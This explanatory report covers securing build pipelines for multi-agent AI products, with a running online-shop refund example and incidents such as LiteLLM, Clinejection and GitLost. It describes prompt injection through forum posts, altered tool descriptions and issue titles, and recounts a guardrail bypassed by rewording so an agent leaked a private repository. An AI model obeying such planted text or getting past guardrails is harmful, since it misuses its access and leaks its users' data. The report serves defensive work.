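# DevSecOps controls for pipelines of several AI models and agents: testing, release gates and monitoring

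## How software delivery is secured, and what a pipeline of AI agents changes

DevSecOps (development, security and operations) is the practice of building security checks into every stage of making, releasing and running software, instead of inspecting it just before launch. Most of the work happens in a build pipeline, the automated system that takes a programmer's change through a fixed series of steps to the servers that customers use. Engineers also call the pipeline CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery, which means merging and testing small changes often instead of making one large release every few months.

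Many products now contain language models, and some chain several together, feeding each model's output to the next. These products still go through a build pipeline, and the usual checks still work on part of each product. But the checks rely on assumptions about how programs behave, and several of those assumptions don't hold for language models.

### From commit to operation

Suppose a programmer at an online shop edits the function that pays refunds. At the commit stage, the edit goes to a repository, which stores every version of the code. A colleague reviews the edit before it is merged into the main version. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, adds that people who can approve merges must not approve their own. Static scanners check the new code for common mistakes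 without running it, such as a database query that an outsider could tamper with.

The build stage turns source code into a package that a server can run. Much of a typical package comes from outside the company, so a dependency scanner compares its libraries with public lists of known flaws. Chandramouli and colleagues want the build to run on an isolated machine and to leave behind an attestation, a signed record of the environment, the tools, the source materials and the finished artifact. The artifact appears in that record as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. Developers do not control the component that signs. (Attackers do go after build systems, and not only finished products.)

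Automated tests then call the refund function with known orders and compare the results with the right answers, while dynamic scanners send hostile inputs to the running program from outside. At release, a policy check blocks any package whose attestations are missing or signed with the wrong keys, and in many companies a named person gives the final approval. In operation, the software writes logs, and suspicious activity in them triggers alerts.

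Signatures and attestations establish that authorised systems built the software, using authorised tools, in the right order. Tests check whether the software does the right thing.

### Models, agents and tools

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The input text, called the prompt, usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and any documents the product adds. Most companies send prompts to a supplier's endpoint, an internet address that returns the model's output, instead of running the model themselves.

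An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives its instructions and a task, and outputs a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. Ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

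An agent pipeline is a product in which several models and agents pass work to one another. Its orchestrator is the code or model that decides which agent acts next and what it receives. The most important attack here is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction.

### A customer-support example

The online shop answers its customers with an agent pipeline built on models from two suppliers, A and B. The orchestrator is ordinary code.

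| Part | Job | Tools | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model | Turns away abusive or irrelevant messages | None | A |
| Router | Sorts the request and picks the agents for it | None | A |
| Research agent | Finds facts about products and shop policy | Policy search, web search, page reader | B |
| Action agent | Looks up orders and issues refunds | Order lookup, refund | A |
| Reply model | Writes the answer to the customer | None | B |

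A customer writes that a $60 kettle leaks and that the maker seems to have recalled it. The screening model passes the message, and the router labels it as a refund request that needs research. The research agent searches the shop's refund policy, searches the web, opens the maker's recall page and a forum thread, and writes a short summary. The orchestrator hands the summary and the customer's message to the action agent, which looks up the order and then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The refund tool is ordinary code that checks that the order exists and that the amount does not exceed the price paid before sending the money. The reply model writes an email. In total, the pipeline makes eleven model calls and six tool calls.

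### The same input can give different outputs

A test that the refund function passes today should pass tomorrow unless someone changes the code. Model output varies from one call to the next, partly by design. The model assigns each candidate token i a score z_i, and the software draws the next token at random with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens. As T approaches 0, nearly all of it goes to the token with the highest score, so a team might expect temperature 0 to make a model repeatable.

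Most hosted services do not reliably return the same text for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a graphics chip multiplies the same matrices a thousand times and gets bit-identical results each time, so the chip alone does not explain the variation. In a passage highlighted by the software developer Simon Willison, the paper gives server load as the main cause. A supplier processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on what other customers are sending. A different batch size changes how the arithmetic is done and therefore how the results are rounded. This shifts the token scores slightly, which occasionally changes which token scores highest, and the text differs from that point on.

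An agent's results can vary enough between identical runs to mislead a test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on 500 programming tasks ten times in each of several set-ups, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical repeats, and setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt, but it solved only 15.5% of them five times out of five.

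Yagubyan tested which parts of an agent's behavior vary between runs by having six models do each of 19 office tasks ten times, at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. The sequence of tools was mostly the same across runs (a similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical), the arguments varied more (0.69), and the final text matched word for word less than 5% of the time. A test that compares wording will therefore fail constantly for no good reason, and Yagubyan recommends checking the tool calls instead. Stable tool sequences correlated with correct results, while variation in the arguments had no significant relation to correctness. The finding about arguments probably does not apply to refunds, because two differently worded search queries can find the same email, but refunding 600 instead of 60 is an error. The models date from 2024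 and 2025, and newer ones may vary less.

### Behaviour can change when the code has not

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts software libraries, which stay the same until the team adopts a new version, with hosted models, whose behaviour can change behind the same address and version name. Its example of such a change is a fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly, from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The example is weaker than the argument because the comparison behind such figures used explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

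Chauvin and colleagues collected better evidence by sending a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten providers and tracking the probabilities of the first token returned. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them on open-weight models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of these changes, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and a shift it detects might not affect any refund.

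Version names only partly identify which model is running. Some are aliases that the supplier moves from one model to the next. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in nineteen months. All nine model developers in the paper's sample offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model now answering is the one in the published safety evaluation.

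A fixed model's behaviour can also change when the software serving it changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company serves its Claude models from three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, so it has to validate every infrastructure change on all three. In August 2025, an update to the serving software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Symptoms included malformed responses and trouble with tool calls.

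Changes to the software around a model can do the same damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three separate product changes, none of which altered the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). In the shop's pipeline, one new sentence in the action agent's prompt, or one new paragraph in the refund policy that the research agent searches, can change who gets a refund. Reviewers won't see such edits if those texts are kept outside the repository.

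### Data can act as an instruction

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and the database would run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the customer's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a web page all reach the model as tokens, and the model only predicts the next one. Training can make a model favour the developer's instructions, and markers can label the rest as data, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in that data. David C thinks it very possible that nobody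 will ever find a way to prevent prompt injection completely.

In the kettle case, suppose someone hid a message to support assistants in the forum thread, claiming that the maker has confirmed the fault and that owners should get refunds without returning anything. The screening model would miss it because it checks only the customer's message. The research agent may copy the claim into its summary. If it does, the action agent receives the claim from another part of the shop's own system instead of from a stranger on a forum. A static scanner would also miss the message because it was never in the repository.

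Attacks of this kind have worked on real products. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential material without any action by the user. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that the surrounding software should treat a model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before acting on it. David C assesses the possible damage as the worst that attackers could do if they directly controlled the agent's tools.

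### Parts that pass alone can fail together

Ordinary software never fully met this assumption, so teams run integration tests as well as tests of single parts. With agents, the parts include prompts, stored memories and tool descriptions. These parts interact through free text, and no type checker or fixed interface limits what one can pass to another.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often updates that are safe separately become unsafe together, without any attacker. They took an agent that updates its own memory, prompts, skills and tools, and tested it with neither update in a pair, each one alone, and both. A pair counted only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and both updates left it useful. In a simulated bank, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) produced a safety violation when combined. On a much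 broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 did (1.5%), and on a third, 2 of 11 did, too few pairs to give a rate. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were safe singly and in every pair but unsafe all together. The experiments used one mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, in a single agent, so the rates are weak evidence about any particular agent pipeline.

Two quick changes could cause such a failure at the shop. One changes the action agent's prompt so that it accepts a recall reported by the research agent as proof of a fault. The other lets the research agent read customer reviews. If the shop makes only the first change, recall reports still come from the maker's website, and if it makes only the second, the action agent still asks for a photograph. If it makes both, a customer can invent a recall in a review, and the action agent may accept it as proof.

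*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that making each component safe on its own does not guarantee that the combined system is safe. In its counterexample, a forbidden capability requires two other capabilities at once, and each of two agents has only one of them. Neither agent can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. The theorem does not establish how often this happens in real systems.

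The same problem can arise over time. Lotfi and Karim describe sequences in which each action passes its own check but the actions together break a rule, such as a series of individually justified hospital discharges that violates a required observation period. At the shop, the equivalent would be twenty small refunds to one customer, each within the limit for a single order. Mistakes can also grow as one agent builds on another's output.

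### What still holds for the surrounding code

Much of the support pipeline is ordinary software: the orchestrator, the refund tool, the order database, and the code that checks a tool call before running it. The old assumptions hold about as well for these parts as they ever did. The refund tool returns the same result for the same call, changes only when someone changes it or a library it uses, and can keep customer text out of its database commands. A conventional test can therefore show that it never refunds more than the order's price, whatever a model outputs.

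Code review and signing also work for prompts and settings if the team keeps them in the repository. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can hash the model file like any other artifact, but a team that uses a hosted model has no file to hash.

Dehghantanha lists the components on which an agent system's security depends. Most of these are also ordinary software: the layer that runs tools and enforces their limits, the store of passwords and keys, and the process that indexes company documents. The list also includes the model's weights and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because tampering with either would undermine everything else. But an untampered model can still be wrong about the kettle. The refund tool can cap the payment at $60, but it cannot check whether the kettle leaks.

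## Recording and verifying every model, prompt and tool

To test, approve or withdraw a version of its product, a team must be able to identify that version exactly. For ordinary software, the commit in the repository is mostly enough, because the same source code and libraries produce the same program. For an agent pipeline, the commit leaves a lot out. The models may run on a supplier's servers, documents such as the refund policy may be stored in a search index, and another company may write the tool descriptions the agent reads.

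A component manifest is a versioned record of every model, prompt, tool, data index and setting in one release. The build pipeline can generate it as a text file each time it runs, so nobody has to update it by hand.

### The fields of the manifest

The online shop's manifest has an entry for each of the five parts of its support pipeline. The entry for the action agent, which looks up orders and issues refunds, might look like this:

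| Field | Entry for the action agent |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier A's dated version name, and the address of the endpoint |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum output length, limit on rounds of the loop |
| Prompt | Path of the prompt file in the repository, and its hash |
| Tools | For order lookup and refund: name, description, argument schema, code version |
| Retrieval index | None (the policy index belongs to the research agent) |
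| Orchestration code | Commit, and the exact version of every library |
| Permission policy | May read orders, may refund up to the price paid; names of the credentials it uses |

The endpoint matters because the same model can behave differently when two companies serve it with different software. If the shop runs an open-weight model itself, it records the hash of the model's files instead.

The model uses a tool's description to decide when to call the tool, and the schema lists the tool's arguments and their types. Editing either can change the model's behaviour as much as editing the prompt. If someone changes the refund tool's description from "amount" to "amount in cents", the action agent may start sending 6000 for a $60 kettle, even though the tool's code hasn't changed.

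A retrieval index is a database of passages that a search tool looks through. Its contents depend on the documents, on how the indexing software cuts them into passages, and on the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that the search can match by meaning, so the manifest has to record all three. A refund policy rarely changes, so the shop can take a snapshot of that index and treat each update as a new release. An index of customer reviews that updates hourly would produce 24 releases a day, so it is more practical to record the index version in the trace of each run. If a tool searches the open web, the manifest can't include the content it searches.

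The manifest includes the permission policy because raising an agent's refund limit changes the risk, even if the agent is otherwise the same. The entry names the credentials but never contains their values, since many people and systems will read the file.

### One identifier for the whole release

Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256. The build pipeline hashes each component c_i and then hashes the list of names and results, always in the same order:

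h_i = H(c_i)

R = H(name_1, h_1, name_2, h_2, …, name_n, h_n)

R identifies the release. Changing even one character in any component changes its h_i and therefore R, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second set of components with the same R. The shop can't hash a hosted model's files, so that model's h_i covers only the version name and the endpoint.

Suppose the shop adds one sentence to the action agent's prompt, so that it accepts a recall reported by the research agent as proof of a fault. With invented and shortened hashes, the two manifests compare like this:

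| Component | In service | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Action agent's prompt | 7c1e | e04b |
| Refund tool's description | 93aa | 93aa |
| Policy index | 5d20 | 5d20 |
| All other components | same | same |
| Release identifier R | b81f | 26c9 |

A reviewer can see that only one prompt has changed. But the new sentence in it changes how the action agent treats the research agent's work, so the test results for b81f don't apply to 26c9, and the team has to rerun the scenarios for the whole pipeline. If the shop records R in every trace, an investigator can later see which prompt was in use when the shop issued a disputed refund.

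The identifier also helps when two changes are safe alone but unsafe together. In the earlier example, suppose a second programmer lets the research agent read customer reviews. That change alone gives a third identifier, and merging both changes gives a fourth, which has no test results yet. So a release gate that looks up results by R will hold the merged version, even if each change passed its tests separately.

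R says nothing about the size of a change. Correcting a typing error and removing the refund limit both produce an entirely new number.

### What signatures and provenance prove

Anyone who can edit a component can probably edit the manifest too, so the manifest needs its own protection, which a digital signature provides. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. A successful check proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show whether the signer was careful or had stolen the key.

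Build provenance, a kind of attestation, records which system built a package, from which source code and with which settings. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades how far a customer can trust such a record. SLSA's *Build* requires only that the record exists at level 1, where forging it is trivial. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which prevents tampering after the build. At level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another and developer-written steps from accessing the signing secrets.

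The difference between levels 2 and 3 mattered in May 2026. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of web programming libraries. They submitted code from a copy of the project, and a misconfigured workflow ran it with the project's own privileges. This code planted files in a cache that the release workflow later used. During the release, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages. The attack, a worm, spread to more than 170 packages, including some under Mistral AI's name.

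The malicious TanStack packages had cryptographically valid provenance. It correctly identified the repository, workflow and builder, so a customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages. SLSA rates the built-in provenance of npm, the registry that distributed them, at level 2, although some reports credited the packages with level 3. SLSA's maintainers argue that a true level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. They have a motive to defend their specification, but the argument holds here because level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting files in another's cache.

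Even level 3 covers only the step from source code to package. If the source code is malicious, a level 3 platform will still build malicious software from it. The level also applies only to the package itself, so a level 3 package can depend on libraries with no provenance.

### Signing model files, and files that run code

An open-weight model usually arrives as a folder of files containing the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing such a folder as one unit. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

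To verify the model, the shop's build pipeline hashes the files it received, compares the results with the list, and checks that the signature on the list comes from the expected publisher. Signing the whole list instead of each file prevents an attacker from combining the genuine weights of one version with the genuine configuration of another, because no signed list contains both. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model to a public hub, chooses it for an application or uses it to make another model.

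Some model files can run code when they are loaded. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch long used for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. One of these instructions calls a function by name, and that function can run commands on the computer. Whoever prepares the file can therefore run code on the machine of anyone who loads it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default accepted only a restricted set of instructions from such files. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. A few models also come with Python files that the loading software will run if the user allows it, and those files need the same review as any other outside code.

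A signature on a pickle file shows who published it, but loading the file can still run code. Teams should therefore check the signature and require the safetensors format.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with partners from more than a dozen countries. It calls for each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, hash, licence and dependencies. The list should include the libraries that other libraries depend on. SBOMs are most useful after someone discovers a flaw, because a company can search them for the affected version instead of searching its servers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide an SBOM, and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework calls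 for similar records.

CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and both have fields for AI. The example entry in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, for a text-to-speech model, names the base model, points to a separate entry for the training data, and reports a word error rate of 3.2% (confidence interval 3.0% to 3.5%). It also lists known limitations, such as much worse performance outside English. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made this version of CycloneDX a formal standard. The AI profile of SPDX has similar fields, including the type of model, its limitations and its energy use.

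In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI system's bill of materials. The seven groups of elements cover the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The system group includes data flows between components, such as communication between agents. But no element is specifically for a prompt, a tool description or a sampling setting, and CISA's general guidance lets a producer leave out files that aren't code. A shop could therefore follow both documents and still omit the sentence that changed who gets a refund. The component manifest has to record more than the bill of materials requires, although a team can store the extra fields in the same file.

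The working group considered a field for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, although it would have been useful for agents. The group also warns that the list isn't enough by itself and needs to be used as input to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

None of these records shows that a model behaves well. If a company trained a model to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase, the model would still pass every check as long as the company signed its files, built its software on a level 3 platform and published a complete bill of materials. The publisher supplies the error rate in a CycloneDX entry, and CISA's guidance does not cover the accuracy or completeness of a bill of materials.

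### A hosted model can change behind its name

Most of these checks can't be applied to a hosted model. Under the G7 guidance, whoever writes the bill of materials enters "unknown" for the hash of a model they can't access. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, observes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. The organization using the model therefore has to rely on the supplier to report which model answered.

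It can still reduce the risk by always using dated version names instead of aliases such as "latest". A supplier can replace the model behind an alias without the product's team changing anything, as happened with the ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat". With a dated name, the supplier has at least promised to keep the model fixed, and moving to a newer model requires a manifest edit, a new R and a new round of tests.

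Suppliers eventually retire dated model versions, and the shop has two suppliers' retirement schedules to follow. After the retirement date, requests to the old name may fail, and the shop has to switch whether or not it has tested a replacement. The manifest should record the announced retirement date of every hosted model, and the build pipeline should warn the team early enough to test a replacement.

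A dated name also doesn't protect against changes in the serving software, like the one that degraded Claude Opus 4.1. To detect these changes, the team needs to repeat tests on a release it hasn't changed. A nightly job can run a fixed set of scenarios, using saved copies of web pages so that changes to the live web don't affect the results. If the results get clearly worse while R and the saved pages stay the same, the likely cause is either a change by the supplier or chance, and more runs can help tell which.

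Full scenarios are too expensive to run every hour. Where a supplier returns token probabilities, the shop could send Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter prompt every hour instead, and start the full tests as soon as the probabilities shift. (Monitoring of live traffic looks for the same kind of drift in real conversations.)

### A tool's description can change after approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools that someone else may run. When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and argument schema. The software then puts the descriptions into the model's prompt. The server can return a different list next time and can send notice of a change during a session.

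Suppose the research agent's web search comes from an outside MCP server. A developer reads the tool's description, finds it harmless and approves the tool. A month later, the server's operator adds a sentence to the description telling the agent to include the customer's name and address in every query "to improve results". The agent may well comply. The shop's scanners would miss the change, because it doesn't alter the shop's repository or any file they read.

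Pinning prevents this. When the shop approves a tool, it stores the complete text the server returned for that tool, along with a hash of the text. At every connection and after every announced change, ordinary code hashes the new text and compares the result with the stored hash. If the hashes differ, the code withholds the tool from the agent and shows a person the old and new versions side by side. Approving the new version changes the manifest, so the tests run again. Pinning reduces availability somewhat, because a server operator who fixes a spelling mistake will disable the shop's web search until someone reviews the change. The shop could instead keep showing the model the approved description, which works until the operator changes the arguments the tool accepts.

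Pinning a tool's description doesn't verify the code behind it. Dehghantanha gives the example of a malicious calculator plug-in that acts only on certain prompts. Its description would never have to change. If the server's software is available as a package, the shop can run a pinned version on its own machines. Otherwise, it can only limit what the tool receives and treat its output as untrusted.

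### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that gives a program one interface to models from many suppliers. The gateway is an attractive target for attackers because it handles the API keys for every supplier in use.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages appear to have searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. Callum McMahon used Claude to help confirm the malware, then reported it to PyPI (Willison, 2026).

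Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) dates PyPI's quarantine to 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM treats anyone who installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 as possibly affected, which is the safer assumption.

The attackers probably got in through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the company's understanding of the causes (they are its chief executive and chief technology officer). LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, without fixing its version, and so ran a compromised copy. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The scanner could read them. The attackers then uploaded their packages straight to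 PyPI, bypassing the official build. (Attackers published a tampered release of the coding agent Cline in a similar way.)

LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main repository, so a customer who reviewed the source code would have found nothing. Provenance could have helped here, unlike in the TanStack case, because the malicious packages never went through LiteLLM's official build. If LiteLLM had been publishing provenance for that build, a customer who accepted only packages with that provenance would have rejected the malicious ones.

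Users of LiteLLM's official container image were protected because the image pins its dependencies. Developers who installed the library without specifying a version were exposed, as were some who had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework or MCP server that installed it as a dependency. LiteLLM posted scripts that search an organisation's build logs for the two affected versions. A company with complete bills of materials could have searched those instead.

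Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, replace the stored passwords with short-lived credentials, and sign releases. They also planned a waiting period before adopting new versions of other people's packages. Waiting gives others time to discover malware but also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

### What a pinned hash leaves open

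Pinning a component by version number gives weak protection, because on some services the project's owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, can point that number to different code. A commit hash always refers to the same code. In March 2025, attackers pointed the version numbers of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 repositories used in their build workflows, to malicious code. Teams that had pinned the component by commit hash were unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), a contributed article that promotes a webinar by the security company Chainguard.

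The article describes how attackers have since adapted. On GitHub, a project and its forks (copies that anyone can make) share their stored commits. An attacker can commit malicious code to a fork, and the hash of that commit will also work under the original project's name. The group that hijacked Trivy in March 2026 used this to make malicious code look like part of GitHub's own checkout tool, and labelled it a security fix. A team that updated its pin to that hash would have pinned the attackers' code. GitHub lets administrators require pinning across an organisation, but the rule checks only that a reference is a full-length hash, which any commit in a fork also has.

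GitHub's workflow lockfiles, generally available since October 28, 2026, close part of this gap. They record the exact commit of each component and of the components it depends on, and they require each commit to exist on a branch of the original project. An attacker who can write to the original project can still get malicious code accepted. Pinning can also miss code that arrives later, because some pinned components build a container image each time they run and download the current versions of their dependencies.

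## Protecting the build system when AI agents work inside it

Pinning and signing protect the components that enter a build pipeline and the package that leaves it. An attacker who gets into the release job can change the product between those two points, and the pipeline will sign the result as usual. Many teams now run AI agents inside the build pipeline to triage issues (bug reports and requests that users post), review code or repair failing builds. These agents assist the developers and aren't part of the product, but some run close to the credentials used to publish it.

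The cases below all happened on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists steps and the events that start them. When one of those events occurs, GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine. The workflow gets a token for the repository and may also hold secrets, such as the password for publishing a package. On a public repository, a stranger can start some workflows by opening an issue, writing a comment or submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

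*GitInject* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in build pipelines, explains that agents are risky there because their job requires them to read issues from anonymous users, pull request descriptions and comments in other people's code. They also inherit the workflow's privileges, so they may be able to use the repository token, run shell commands on the machine and post comments that anyone can read. This combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

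Text from outsiders could reach a repair agent even though the online shop's repository is private and strangers can't open issues in it. The agent would read build logs, which include whatever outside libraries print, and staff may paste customers' complaints into bug reports. If the agent ran in the same environment as the release credentials, an attacker could use it to remove the refund cap, and the build pipeline would compute a valid identifier R for the altered release.

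### How an issue could reach Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains how a stranger could use this workflow to compromise Cline's published software.

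The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could use the title to tell Claude to install a package. The package could come from a fork of Cline's repository and still appear under Cline's name, like the Trivy hijackers' fake version of GitHub's checkout tool. Packages can contain a script that runs during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository with his own API key, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt.

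At this point the attacker would have had little to steal. The workflow's token could read but not change the code, and could write to issues. The only secret directly within reach was an Anthropic API key.

An attacker could get further in through the build cache, which stores files such as downloaded libraries so later builds don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub Actions, all workflows that run on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if their files contain nothing about caching. So the triage workflow shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version.

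GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete one. But since November 2025, GitHub has removed the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the real entries, then save malicious ones under the same names. The nightly job, which holds publishing credentials, would load and run the malicious files at about 2 a.m. UTC.

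Cline's production release job didn't use the cache, but production releases were still exposed because the nightly credentials could publish them too. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two registries for editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension. The npm registry ties a token to a package, and Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool as the same package.

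### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up three times, got no answer beyond a ticket number and published his findings on February 9. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the team removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension registries, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

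On February 10, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its old tokens. But one npm token still worked, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used it to publish an unauthorised version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it went live, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory on the incident.

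The package differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script, which installed an unrelated open-source agent called OpenClaw on the user's computer. The advisory rates the severity as low, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish malware.

How the intruder got the token is less certain. Khan found strange failures in Cline's nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3, in which a clean-up step failed without printing anything. Cacheract, his public tool for poisoning caches, can cause this symptom, so it looks as if someone poisoned Cline's cache before the flaw became public. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says the entry point is unclear. Cline describes what an attacker could have done but does not identify an issue used in the attack. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026)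 states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. This is probably right, but it is an inference from the cache failures and the timing.

### GitLost: a leak without a shell

An agent can do damage without shell access. GitHub's Agentic Workflows let teams write a workflow in plain English for an agent to carry out. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Noma made such an agent publish the contents of a private repository.

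The researchers' workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue's title and body, post a comment on it and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. In a public repository, the researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. An automation assigned it, and the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted the contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording the request.

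The GitLost leak required both the model's tendency to follow text it reads and read access to a private repository. That access is a setting, and an agent that answers public issues rarely needs it. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw, which may be true of the model's tendency to follow text. GitLost was a demonstration, and it gives no estimate of how many organisations have granted their agents access to private repositories.

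### September 2026: an attack that needed no model

Some workflows will run text submitted by a stranger even when no AI agent is involved. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report on a campaign that the security company Radware found while studying prompt injection. On September 1, someone posted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, with 77 of the posts made within 43 minutes. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a normal history of development work, so the attacker had probably hijacked them.

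Each post contained a shell command inside an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page. The command was written to collect the workflow's environment variables, where secrets are often kept, and send them to the attacker's server. It worked only if a workflow inserted the post's text into a shell script. GitHub inserts the text before the shell starts, so the shell receives a single script with nothing to mark which part came from the post.

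Radware found evidence that the command had run in two cases. It can't say whether the attacker gained write access or changed any code.

Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a complete fix. The workflow can put the stranger's text in a variable for the script to read, so that the shell treats it as data rather than commands. Static scanners can also find the mistake. GitHub recommends running its CodeQL scanner, which is free for public repositories, on workflow files.

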